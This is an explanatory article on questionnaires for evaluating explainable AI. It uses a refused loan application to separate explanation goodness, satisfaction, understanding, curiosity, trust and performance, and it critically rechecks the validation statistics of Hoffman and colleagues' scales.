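# Questionnaires for Explanation Satisfaction and Curiosity in Explainable AI

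## What explanation questionnaires are meant to measure

Explainable AI (XAI) covers AI systems, and methods added to them, that give people reasons for outputs or explain how the system works. Developers need to know whether these explanations are any good, and an easy way to find out is to ask the people who read them. In a questionnaire, readers typically rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a few statements about the explanation, and their ratings produce a score. Much of the later work starts from three short instruments that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018): the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the Explanation Goodness Checklist and the Curiosity Checklist.

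Questionnaire scores are easy to collect, but people can misread them easily because "Is the explanation any good?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

### One refused loan, several questions

In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a man applies online for a loan of $71,000. An automated system refuses him and explains the decision only by listing the factors it considered, in alphabetical order. He earns $3,069 a month, has no co-applicant with an income, and has a good credit history. He has no dependents and is a graduate, male, unmarried, and not self-employed. He wants to buy in an urban area and asked for a term of 480 months (forty years). This is a realistic case in which the explanation is accurate but doesn't identify which factor led to the refusal.

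Here is what an evaluator could want to know about it.

| Concept | Question about the refusal | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Is the list clear, precise and complete enough, taken by itself? | Independent researchers or experts, before any applicant works with it |
| Explanation satisfaction | Does the applicant feel that he now understands enough? | His ratings, afterwards |
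| Self-reported understanding | How well does he say he understands the system? | His ratings |
| Tested understanding | Can he predict what the system would do with a different application? | His predictions, checked against the system |
| Curiosity | What did he want to find out? | His reasons, at the moment he asks |
| Trust | Does he believe the system, and does it deserve belief? | His ratings, set against the system's record |
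| Performance | Does anyone decide better for having read the list? | The decisions themselves |

Hoffman and colleagues use *goodness* to mean a judgment, made in advance and out of context, about properties of the explanation such as clarity and precision. They want judges who did not build the system. Such a judge might fault the list for giving no weights, or praise it for being short and plain, without needing to meet the applicant. They also hold that being an explanation is "not a property of statements, it is an interaction", since what counts as one depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. This view fits a little awkwardly with a checklist of properties, and it helps explain why they wanted a separate measure for users.

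The 2018 definition of *satisfaction* is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process being explained. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the revised version of the work, changes "understand" to "*sufficiently* understand." What suffices depends on the person, so a user's satisfaction can differ from the explanation's goodness. If our applicant only wanted to check that the lender had his income right, seeing $3,069 satisfies him, even though any judge would call the explanation thin. But a superb ten-page account of the scoring model may leave him feeling that he understands nothing.

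Understanding has two entries because people can misjudge how well they understand something. A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for explainable AI, a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate the system, and know its limits. Suppose the system rejected the application because of its forty-year term, but the applicant thinks the reason was his income. He may say he understands the decision perfectly, but if asked whether the system would approve the same application with a twenty-year term, he would wrongly say no. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar on evaluating XAI, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding to see whether they match, since overconfident users will overuse the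 system and underconfident users will underuse it.

Self-reported understanding is also closely related to satisfaction, and the 2018 definition makes the two hard to distinguish. Adding "sufficiently" to the definition separates them somewhat. An applicant who has only the roughest idea of how the system works, but needs no more than that, would report low understanding and high satisfaction. Another can follow the scoring method in detail and remain dissatisfied because nobody will tell him the cut-off. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and *tested* understanding.

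*Curiosity* concerns what the applicant wanted to know. Psychologists use the term epistemic curiosity for the desire to learn new ideas, close gaps in one's knowledge and solve problems. A violated expectation can trigger it. The applicant has a good credit history and expected to be approved, so his question is probably "why didn't it approve me?" or "what would it have done if I had asked for less?" Both correspond to entries in a table of ten such "triggers" that Hoffman and colleagues drew up. The list of factors tells him only what the system looked at. A judge could rate the list highly as an answer to that question, and the applicant would still be as curious as before. An applicant who never wondered about anything, on the other hand, can be satisfied at once. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that explanations can suppress curiosity by giving people too much detail or no way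 to ask questions, so an applicant who has stopped asking may have his answer or may have given up.

To illustrate *trust*, the loan case needs a second person, a loan officer who sees the system's recommendation and can follow or override it. The officer relies on the system, but the applicant does not in the ordinary sense, because he is the subject of its decision. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is behaviour such as adopting a recommendation or delegating a task, from trust, which is a relation between someone who trusts and someone or something trusted, in a particular context. For example, the officer may follow the system because her manager insists, without trusting it at all.

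Another question is whether trust is warranted. Hoffman and colleagues stress that people always have some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and that a user can reasonably trust a system for one task and doubt it for another. A good explanation may therefore lower trust. If it lists gender and marital status among the factors in a decision, an applicant could find it clear, feel fully satisfied that he understands the decision, and have good reason to trust the system less.

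The opposite case, in which people like the explanations of a system they ought to doubt, is more worrying. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had people review loan applications with the help of two models, one about 90% accurate and one deliberately damaged to about 65%. On five-point scales, mean trust rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one, and mean ratings of the explanations rose from 2.81 to 4.15. Participants were also more accepting of the damaged model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The study had only fifteen participants across four explanation conditions, so it illustrates the problem more than it provides evidence of it.

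*Performance*, finally, is about results. For the officer, it means approving loans that borrowers will repay. For the applicant, it might mean reapplying with a shorter term and getting the money. An officer can perform well by following an accurate system that she neither understands nor cares about. She can also understand the system thoroughly and do no better because she lacks the time or authority to act on what she knows. Performance can be hard to score. Stumpf and colleagues note that the truth about loans is only partly available, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

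### The Hoffman model of explaining

Although these things can vary independently, people might expect a satisfaction score to be informative about the rest because there is a plausible account of how they are linked. The questionnaires came out of a project that needed such an account. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an XAI programme in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). User satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust were already on the list of things to measure in Gunning's slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), before the team existed.

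The psychology team, Hoffman's, put them in order. A user first receives some instruction and forms an initial mental model of the task and the AI system. She then works with the system, which gives her explanations along the way, and she revises her mental model in their light. If the explanations are good, and satisfy her, the revised model is a good one. A good mental model in turn lets her trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. An evaluator can attach a measure at each point: goodness criteria and a satisfaction test to the explanation, a test of understanding to the mental model, a performance test to the work. (Curiosity has no place in this diagram. Hoffman and colleagues give it a second one, drawn from the learner's side.)

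Each link in that chain is a hypothesis. The 2018 text introduces the chain with the words "by hypothesis", and its predictions include that performance will improve as a result of satisfying explanations and that performance will depend on the quality of the user's mental model. How firmly each link holds matters in practice, because if they all held firmly, a researcher could use a satisfaction scale alone to infer users' understanding and performance, without the expensive tests that measure them.

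An explanation may not correct a user's mental model. One of the teams in the DARPA programme concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that users quickly form deeply entrenched mental models, and that replacing a wrong one takes consistent and compelling explanations. An applicant who has already decided that his income was the problem may overlook evidence that it wasn't. Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can reinforce a flawed mental model.

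The link from mental model to performance has more support. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites work in which better mental models led to higher performance when people and AI worked together. But Hoffman and colleagues cite older evidence that people can run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They rightly conclude that no one should assume performance matches the quality of the mental model.

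*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) disputes the idea that trust requires a mental model, because people routinely trust automation whose inner workings are opaque to them. It also argues that the theory leaves unclear how much detail a mental model needs. The second criticism seems fair. The first addresses a stronger claim than the one in the 2018 model, which concerns *appropriate* trust. Plenty of people trust a lift without knowing how it works, but knowing when not to get into one takes at least some idea of how lifts fail. The first criticism still has some force, because a loan officer might learn how a system fails from its track record, without any explanation.

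In the 2023 revision, Hoffman's group say that their diagram is "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological or cognitive model. They do not list the reasons there, but later passages suggest what some of them may be. People rarely make sense of a complex system by going once through a fixed series of stages, and their trust does not settle at a single stable value. The group keep the diagram because it shows where an evaluator has to measure something. It is probably best used as a guide to what to measure, with the links between the measurements still to be tested.

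### What makes a questionnaire a measurement

Psychologists call satisfaction a *latent* concept because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from its visible effects, in this case an applicant's answers to a questionnaire. Each statement or question is an *item*. Most satisfaction questionnaires use a *Likert format*, in which applicants answer each item on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, usually with five or seven steps. The evaluator then adds up or averages the answers.

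Why several items, when one would be quicker? The traditional reasoning, classical test theory, treats any observed score as a true score plus random error. The applicant misreads one item, hesitates over another, ticks the wrong box on a third. If these slips are random they tend to cancel out over several items, and the total lands closer to the truth than any single answer would. In symbols, the answer to item *i* is

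*y*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *δ*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the latent satisfaction, *λ*ᵢ (the item's *loading*) expresses how strongly the item reflects it, and *δ*ᵢ is the error. The reasoning has a known weak spot. It treats the items as repeated, independent attempts to measure the same thing, and as *Scale validation in applied health research* points out, that would require restoring respondents to their original state after each answer.

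*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement is free of random error. An evaluator can assess it by giving the same people the same questionnaire twice (test-retest reliability) or by comparing several judges' ratings of the same explanation (inter-rater reliability, the natural choice for a goodness checklist). She can also check how closely the items of one questionnaire correlate with each other (*internal consistency*). This last method is popular, probably in part because it needs only one sitting.

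A questionnaire has *validity* if it measures the concept it is named after. Three kinds of evidence are common for explanation scales. *Content validity* means that the items cover the concept, which experts usually judge. A satisfaction scale with no item on whether the explanation was detailed enough would be incomplete. *Known-groups validity* means that scores differ between cases that ought to differ. If half the applicants receive a proper account of their refusal and the other half receive a garbled one, equal satisfaction scores would indicate a problem. *Discriminant validity* means that the scale measures something distinct from what related scales measure. If satisfaction scores and trust scores are nearly interchangeable, the two scales may be measuring the same thing.

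Authors do not use these labels consistently. Hoffman and colleagues use "discriminant validity" for the comparison of good with bad explanations, which is called known-groups validity here. The definition of "construct validity" they quote (how far an instrument spans the domain of the concept) is close to what most people mean by content validity. A study's procedure is therefore a safer guide to what was tested than the label.

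The statistic that nearly every study reports is *Cronbach's alpha*, an index of internal consistency. In its standardised form it depends on only two numbers, the number of items *k* and the mean correlation *r* between pairs of items:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a scale has seven items with a mean correlation of 0.5, its alpha is 3.5 divided by 4, or 0.875. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent, so this scale is good. Adding seven more items of the same quality leaves the mean correlation at 0.5 but raises alpha to 7 divided by 7.5, or 0.93, simply because the scale has more items.

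Alpha is also a poor guide to whether the items measure one thing. Researchers examine that with *factor analysis*, which starts from the correlations between all pairs of items and looks for a smaller number of underlying factors that could have produced them. It also estimates each item's loading on each factor, which is how strongly the two are related. If all the items load on a single factor, it makes sense to add them up into a single score, but if they fall into two clusters, the total mixes two things. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher infers the number of factors from the data, whereas in a confirmatory one she specifies the structure beforehand and tests how well it fits.

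A made-up example shows why this check is needed. Suppose a questionnaire about the loan refusal has eight items, four on whether the explanation is clear and four on whether the lender is fair. Items correlate at 0.7 within each set and 0.2 across sets. The average correlation over all 28 pairs is about 0.41, which gives a high alpha of 0.85 even though the total score combines two loosely related opinions. An applicant who found the explanation clear but the lender unfair would score in the middle of the scale, close to someone with no strong views on either. A principal component analysis would show two large components, accounting for 3.9 and 2.3 of the eight units of variance, while the other six account for 0.3 each.

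*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describes internal consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a scale to have a single dimension. Researchers still commonly treat a high alpha as evidence that a scale measures one construct. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study whose authors did this with alphas of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.92. Hoffman and colleagues blur the related distinction between reliability and validity in their review of trust scales, where they report high alphas as the outcome of "validity analysis".

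Even when factor analysis finds a single clean factor, it doesn't show what that factor is. A questionnaire can get a very high alpha by asking the same question eight times in slightly different words, since near-synonyms correlate strongly whatever they are about. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for this overlap. Well-written items can also produce a high alpha without measuring satisfaction with the explanation. Suppose researchers give a sensible satisfaction scale to a hundred people whom a lender refused and a hundred whom it approved. If the refused applicants are annoyed and mark every item down, while the approved applicants are pleased and mark every item up, the items will correlate strongly. Alpha will be high and factor analysis will find one factor, but that factor will reflect the loan decision.

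## How the Explanation Satisfaction Scale was built and tested

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is short: eight statements about an explanation, with five grades of agreement for each. Hoffman and colleagues drafted it from the psychological literature, had 35 people at a DARPA meeting vote on the draft, and then had eight volunteers try it out on good and bad explanations. They concluded that the scale "is valid". The steps were reasonable ones. But the studies were small, and several of the published figures don't fit together when one works them through. (All such checks below are the writer's own arithmetic on the figures in the 2018 paper.)

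### From trust research to nine draft items

The team began with a list of what people seem to want from an explanation. They drew on Muir's work from the 1980s and 1990s on trust between people and machines, and on a driving experiment reported in *Does projection into use improve trust and exploration?* (Cahour and Forzy, 2009). Nine people drove on the open road with a cruise control system they had never used. Before the drive, some read a description of its functions, some read a description of how to use it, including in difficult situations, and some watched a film of it in use. The drivers rated their trust in the system at the start, after the presentation and after the drive. They started with a rather idealistic picture of cruise control, and their trust fell when the presentation, especially the film, showed them that using it wasn't so simple. Their trust rose again once they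 drove. The drivers who had watched the film also understood the system more deeply.

So the scale grew out of research on trust, which probably explains some of the questionnaire's content. Trust research is a reasonable source, since a driver deciding whether to rely on cruise control needs much of what a good explanation provides.

Hoffman and colleagues took seven attributes from their reading: understandability, the feeling of satisfaction, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They turned these into nine statements. Usefulness became two statements, one on whether the explanation tells the user how to use the system and one on whether it serves the user's goals. Detail also became two, one on whether there is enough and one on whether some is irrelevant. The other five attributes became one statement each.

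Understanding and satisfaction belong in the scale by definition. Accuracy belongs less obviously, because the item is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the *system* is, and many satisfying explanations don't address that. Suppose the man whom the lender refused gets a letter saying that the system never approves forty-year terms and would have approved twenty. He may feel that he understands perfectly and still truthfully disagree that the letter shows how accurate the system is. The item would then have a low loading, because answers would depend mostly on something other than satisfaction. A factor analysis would show whether this happens, but Hoffman and colleagues did not report one for the scale.

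### The vote at the DARPA meeting

To check content validity, the team surveyed experts at a meeting of researchers from the DARPA programme. Of the 35 who filled in the form, 21 were researchers, professors or research managers, six were software engineers, four were graduate students, one was a test pilot, and three didn't name a profession. By field, fifteen called themselves computer scientists and only three called themselves psychologists. Most of them build or study AI systems, so the vote reflects their idea of what makes an explanation satisfying, and other groups, such as loan applicants, might have voted differently.

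For each draft item, the raters had to choose between "essential", "useful but not essential" and "not necessary" for measuring explanation satisfaction. The method comes from Lawshe, who proposed it in 1975 along with a statistic, the *content validity ratio*:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of raters and *n* is the number who call the item essential. The ratio rescales the share of "essential" votes to run from −1 (no raters) through 0 (half) to +1 (all).

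A ratio slightly above zero could easily be luck. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculate how far above zero an item has to get. They suppose that every rater tosses a coin between "essential" and "not essential", and look for the smallest number of "essential" votes that would turn up by chance no more than 5% of the time. With 35 raters the answer is 23 votes, which chance alone would reach 4.5% of the time, and the ratio is then 0.314. Small panels have to be almost unanimous: seven votes out of seven, or nine out of ten. A panel of 20 needs 15 votes, for a ratio of 0.50. (Anyone running such a vote should use their table or Lawshe's original one. They warn against a rival table from 2012, whose values are too low because its authors left out a standard correction.)

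Hoffman and colleagues changed *n* in the ratio to count the raters who called an item either "essential" or "useful". They kept an item if more than half the raters gave one of those answers.

The choice of count can change the result substantially. Suppose that of 35 raters, 20 call an item essential, 10 call it useful, and 5 call it unnecessary. By Lawshe's count, *n* is 20 and the ratio is 2.5 divided by 17.5, or 0.14. The item fails because it needs 23 votes. By the broader count, *n* is 30 and the ratio is 12.5 divided by 17.5, or 0.71, so the item looks excellent. If all 35 raters found an item useful but not essential, Lawshe's ratio would be −1, the worst possible, and the broader one would be +1.

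Counting "useful" votes along with "essential" ones also raises the ratio expected by chance. Someone who ticks one of three boxes at random will pick "essential" or "useful" two times in three, so the expected ratio for an item rated at random is 0.33. To beat random ticking at the 5% level, an item would need 29 of the 35 votes, a ratio of 0.66.

The paper reports its results by group, not by item. The average ratio was 0.43 among people with a PhD, 0.60 among computer scientists, 0.43 among self-described researchers, and 0.57 among the others. Hoffman and colleagues compare these averages with a critical value of 0.50, which they attribute to Ayre and Scally. They consider the agreement "reasonably high" given the size of their sample, although two of the four averages are below the critical value.

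The averages can't be compared with 0.50, because Ayre and Scally's critical values apply only to single items. The values also depend on the size of the panel, and are 0.50 for 16 or 20 raters and 0.314 for 35, as above. All four averages are higher than 0.314, but that threshold assumes Lawshe's narrower count.

There is something odder about those four averages. Here they are beside the critical values for panels of the same size.

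| Group | Number of people | Average ratio in the 2018 paper | Ayre and Scally's critical value for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 15 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Researchers | 21 | 0.43 | 0.429 |
| Others | 14 (the remainder of the 35) | 0.57 | 0.571 |
| People with a PhD | Not stated | 0.43 | 0.429, if there were 21 |

An average over nine items could take almost any value, so it would be quite a coincidence for three groups to match their own thresholds exactly. It seems more likely that somebody looked up the ratio each group needed, and the paper then reported those numbers as the groups' results. This is a guess, and only the original votes could settle it. If it's right, the paper contains no actual content validity ratios, only the report that more than half the raters found each surviving item essential or useful.

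Hoffman and colleagues also note that the computer scientists and electrical engineers agreed with each other more than the psychologists did. They attribute this to the psychologists' high ratings of the item on the user's goals. But with only three psychologists, a single vote changes an item's ratio by 0.67, so the difference may be due to chance.

Only one draft item was dropped, the one on irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing. It was the only *reverse-scored* item, meaning that agreement with it counted against the explanation. The confusion may have come from the rating task as much as from the item, because raters had to judge whether "contains irrelevant details" was essential for measuring satisfaction when it describes something that reduces satisfaction. Asking whether the explanation contains *no* irrelevant details would probably have fixed this. *Conceptual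 Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) still lists "No Irrelevant Details" among the judgments that make up satisfaction.

Dropping the item created two problems. Users now have no direct way to report that an explanation is too detailed, because the remaining item on detail covers only whether there is enough. Also, agreement indicates satisfaction on all eight remaining items, so a participant who ticks "agree" throughout without reading gets a high satisfaction score. A reverse-scored item gives researchers some chance of identifying such participants.

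### Eight items for users and seven questions for judges

The Explanation Goodness Checklist is the companion instrument for independent judges, and the two lists nearly match.

| Attribute | Satisfaction Scale: users rate their agreement from 1 to 5 | Goodness Checklist: judges answer yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The explanation lets me understand how the system works | It helps me understand how the system works |
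| Satisfaction | It is satisfying | It is satisfying |
| Detail | It has enough detail | It has enough detail |
| Completeness | It seems complete | It is complete enough |
| Use | It tells me how to use the system | It is "actionable": it helps me know how to use the system |
| Goals | It is useful for my goals | (no question) |
| Accuracy | It shows me how accurate the system is | It lets me know how accurate or reliable the system is |
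| Trust | It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | It lets me know how trustworthy the system is |

Users answer one instrument after they have worked with the system, and independent judges answer the other beforehand. The judges' instrument has no question about users' goals, which makes sense because a judge who has never met the users can't know what they are trying to do.

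The other seven questions fit less well, because the checklist is supposed to be about properties of the explanation, and a judge who answers that an explanation is "satisfying", or that it "helps me understand", is reporting her own reaction. She also probably knows more than the users do. For example, three machine-learning researchers might look at the alphabetical list of factors in the loan refusal. They know what such a system does with income and credit history, so they may well tick "yes" for understanding even though the applicant would not understand the list.

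The checklist omits some things that only an expert can judge. It has no separate questions on clarity and precision, although Hoffman and colleagues name these as the properties on which the literature agrees. It also has no question on veridicality or fidelity, roughly whether the explanation is true to the system, which came first when Hoffman listed the literature's criteria for goodness a year later. Its question about accuracy concerns the system rather than the explanation. A judge who notices that an explanation misdescribes the system therefore has nowhere to record it, and neither do users, who mostly can't notice such errors. A team that uses the checklist would do well to add a question on fidelity.

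A study that uses the checklist would also benefit from having at least two judges and reporting how far they agree, since the 2018 and 2023 papers give no agreement figures for it. Raw percentages can overstate agreement on yes/no questions because judges sometimes agree by chance. Two judges who each say "yes" 80% of the time without looking at the explanation will agree on 68% of the questions on average (64% both yes, 4% both no). Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

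Still, it is useful that the two lists are nearly identical. If the judges tick "yes" for detail and completeness but users rate the same explanation low on both, the developers learn that they wrote it for the wrong audience. If the two questionnaires were unrelated, the developers couldn't tell whether the gap came from the wording.

### An alpha that does not match its correlations

Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the scale, correlations between single items and the total of 0.41 to 0.76, and an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of items. They describe this as excellent internal consistency.

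These figures can't all be right, at least as labelled. Eight items with a mean correlation of 0.71 have a standardised alpha of 5.68 divided by 5.97, or 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 would require a mean correlation of only 0.43. Ordinary alpha can be lower than standardised alpha if some items vary more than others. But to bring 0.95 down to 0.86, the answers to one item would have to spread about four times as widely as the answers to the other seven.

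The correlations with the total also support the lower figure. If pairs of items correlated at 0.71, the average item would correlate with the total at more than 0.8, but the highest such correlation in the paper is 0.76. The 0.71 may be the average item-total correlation, mislabeled, since that average comes to almost exactly 0.71 for eight items with an alpha of 0.86. This is only just possible, though, because one item correlates with the total at 0.41, so the other seven would all have to be close to 0.75, near the maximum of 0.76.

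A larger uncertainty is that the paper does not make clear whose answers produced the alpha of 0.86. It reports the alpha directly after the vote at the DARPA meeting and before the test with volunteers. If the alpha describes the 35 raters, it is based on votes about whether items are essential, and it shows that people who considered one item essential tended to consider the others essential too. The raters were not rating an explanation, so the alpha would not measure how consistently users answer. If it describes the eight volunteers, the answers are of the right kind, but eight people are far too few to estimate an alpha precisely. Either way, 0.86 is a weak basis for expecting good reliability in a new study.

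### Good and bad explanations of cruise control

A satisfaction scale should give better scores to better explanations. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues chose three subjects: how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes, and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote a good explanation of each. The researchers wrote the bad explanations, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. They label this known-groups test "discriminant validity".

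The bad explanations have different flaws. The one about phones mostly lacks detail. It describes a phone that has very accurate maps, locates itself and works out the shortest route. The good version adds the satellites, the map service that does the calculating, and the traffic data. The bad explanation of cruise control has too much technical detail, including magnets, pulse frequencies and a screw-drive motor, and it wrongly describes the device as adjusting the car's gears. The good version is plainer and includes the fact that the system does not brake when the car goes downhill.

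In the good version of the hurricane explanation, the computer divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how the wind and moisture in each affect its neighbours. In the bad version, it looks up past hurricanes that began in the same place and picks the path that most of them took. The bad version is false but tidy, and a reader who knows no meteorology might find it satisfying. If she gave it a high score, the scale would have correctly measured satisfaction as defined, but her score would have counted against the scale in this test.

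Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the team's institute, rated the explanations. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.40, and the bad ones scored 30.00, with a standard deviation of 11.46. The difference was very large, at one and a half standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 1.5). The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this big if the two kinds of explanation actually scored the same, was below .08 but above the conventional limit of .05. Hoffman and colleagues call the result marginally significant.

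The first problem is that eight five-point items can't add up to 42.75. The highest possible total is 40.

The second is the test statistic, which the paper prints as *F*(1,6) = .455. An *F* that small would give a *p*-value of about .5. If four volunteers rated good explanations and four others rated bad ones, the means and standard deviations give a pooled standard deviation of 8.45, a *d* of 1.51, an *F* of 4.55 and a *p* of .077. These values agree with the paper except for the decimal point in *F*, so .455 is almost certainly a misprint that does not affect the result.

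The impossible mean of 42.75 is harder to correct, but the volunteers may have answered on a seven-point scale. Eight seven-point items can total 56, and four totals of 46, 44, 43 and 38, for example, give both that mean and the reported standard deviation of 3.40. The same paper prints some trust questions with seven points, so a seven-point trial version of the satisfaction scale is quite plausible. The nine-item draft with five-point answers cannot explain the figures, because its maximum is 45 and no four whole-number totals of 45 or less produce both. If the volunteers did use seven points, they tested a different form of the scale from the five-point one that the paper offers readers.

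The team prepared three subjects, but the analysis has only two "objects to be explained". The paper does not say which one is missing, or why.

Even with the figures corrected, eight people are too few to show much. If there were two groups of four, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 12.75 points runs from about −2 to 27, so the true difference could be zero or very large. Scores also varied considerably among the four who rated the bad explanations (standard deviation 11.46). The test also differed from the scale's intended use. The volunteers read short texts about how familiar technologies work, whereas the scale is for people who have just worked with an AI system and received its explanations. Even if the scale can distinguish an expert's explanation of cruise control from a deliberately bad one, it may not distinguish between two competent explanations of the same loan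 refusal, which is the comparison a developer usually needs.

### Evidence since 2018

The 2023 revision, *Measures for explainable AI*, doesn't correct these figures. It leaves out the validation figures altogether, including the content validity ratios, the alpha and the test of good against bad explanations. Its printed list of items also omits the one on trust. Its tone is more modest. Hoffman's group now say that they evaluated their measures only in "small-scale, targeted studies", that psychometric research on XAI scales would be valuable, and that they don't regard the scales as final. They mention that work by others has included "the validation of XAI metrics", but they give no numbers and don't say whether the satisfaction scale was among those metrics.

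A mostly technical panel found the eight items relevant, and the scores of eight readers leaned in the expected direction. This evidence makes the scale a sensible draft, but the 2018 paper alone does not show that it works.

Later researchers have kept using the items, often with changes. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites the vote on the nine draft questions, then uses a similar list that focuses more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction, which seems wise given the doubts about the accuracy item. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses all eight items, reworded for a "trained model". Its item on usefulness refers to "the intended goals" instead of *my* goals, so users could agree with it even if they hadn't found the explanations useful themselves.

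Some of these studies also report new reliability figures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.746 for a German translation of the eight items, which is acceptable by the usual rule of thumb but well below the original 0.86. An alpha of 0.746 implies a mean correlation between items of about 0.27, compared with 0.43 for the original alpha. The 2018 paper reports a mean correlation of 0.71. The translation or the material may have weakened the correlations. Lower correlations would also be expected if accuracy, usefulness and detail are partly separate opinions that a total score combines.

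Other items may be too similar to each other. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which adapted its questions from earlier XAI research, found a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability in a confirmatory factor analysis. The study kept the two concepts separate on theoretical grounds, but its participants evidently made almost no distinction between them. Its questions may differ from those of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Still, Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, so users of their scale may well answer the items on understanding and satisfaction in much the same way. An average correlation of 0.27 could include a few such near-duplicates among many weakly correlated pairs. Researchers with a few hundred completed questionnaires could check this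 by tabulating all 28 correlations and running a factor analysis.

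## Finding out why users want an explanation: the Curiosity Checklist

Whether an explanation satisfies a user depends a good deal on what they wanted to know, and two people who click the same "explain" button may want to know different things. The satisfaction scale doesn't measure this, because users fill it in afterwards and rate only the explanation they received. The Curiosity Checklist consists of one question, "Why have you asked for an explanation?", and six possible reasons. Users tick all that apply.

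### Noticing a gap

The theory behind the checklist starts with the psychologist Berlyne, who studied curiosity from the 1950s onwards. He traced epistemic curiosity to features of what a person encounters, such as novelty, surprise and incongruity. Loewenstein emphasized the person instead, proposing in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

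The gap has to be modest, as Liquin and Lombrozo (2020), in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, summarise the theory: large enough to show that there is something to learn, but small enough for an answer to seem within reach. (In two of their own studies they did find a bend of this kind, but such a slight one that a straight line described the data nearly as well. The less sure people were of an answer, the more curious they were.)

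The man the lender refused has a modest gap in his knowledge. He knows which factors the system considered but not which ones counted against him. If the lender had sent him several thousand numerical weights from the model, he might not have known where to begin. And if he is wrongly certain that his income was the reason, he sees no gap and has nothing to ask. This is a problem for any measure of curiosity, because people report only the gaps they notice.

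A violated expectation triggers curiosity by exposing a gap, and according to *Measures for explainable AI* people then put effort into closing it.

Litman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had earlier distinguished two kinds of curiosity. People can want to know something because learning it would be enjoyable (interest), or because not knowing it bothers them (deprivation). A hobbyist who plays with a loan calculator is probably curious out of interest, and our applicant out of deprivation. Both could tick the same box, because the checklist doesn't record the difference.

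### Setting the trait questionnaires aside

Psychologists already had questionnaires for curiosity. Hoffman and colleagues considered the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory, the Need for Cognition scale (roughly, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and Litman's own scales for interest and deprivation. They used none of them because these scales treat curiosity as a lasting trait. An applicant could strongly disagree with a typical item, about liking to discover new places to go, and still be desperate to know why the lender turned him down.

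Later results mostly support the decision. In *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave people AI help only when they requested it, and measured three traits: need for cognition, epistemic curiosity and the second version of the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory. None of these made a significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance on the AI. People who scored higher on the Inventory requested AI help less often, the opposite of what a researcher using it to predict requests would have expected. They were also more confident, so perhaps they felt they could manage without help.

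*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) included two curiosity traits in a study of a tutoring system that gives students hints and can explain why it gave them. The traits, joy in learning new things and a wish to close gaps in one's knowledge because they cause tension, correspond closely to Litman's pair. The paper highlights the effects of need for cognition, conscientiousness and reading proficiency, but not of either curiosity trait.

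Conati and colleagues also cite two studies by Millecamp and colleagues of a music recommender. Need for cognition affected how explanations changed users' confidence in the playlists they had built when users had to open the explanations themselves, but not when the explanations were always visible. A trait scale can therefore be worth including when users must request explanations, but it doesn't measure what they want explained.

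### Six reasons to ask

Participants receive the checklist whenever they ask for an explanation. This timing is sensible because a person questioned an hour later would probably reconstruct her reason for asking, and the explanation she had since read would influence it.

Here are the six reasons, each with an invented answer. Suppose the system refused the loan because of its forty-year term and would have refused it whatever the applicant earned.

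| Reason on the checklist | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| I want to know what the AI just did | It refused the application because of the term |
| I want to know that I understand this AI system correctly | Feedback on his own theory: no, income was not the reason |
| I want to understand what the AI will do next | It will refuse any new application with a forty-year term |
| I want to know why the AI did not make some other decision | It approves only terms of thirty years or less |
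| I want to know what the AI would have done if something had been different | With a twenty-year term, it would have approved the loan |
| I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed | A good credit history does not make up for a long term |

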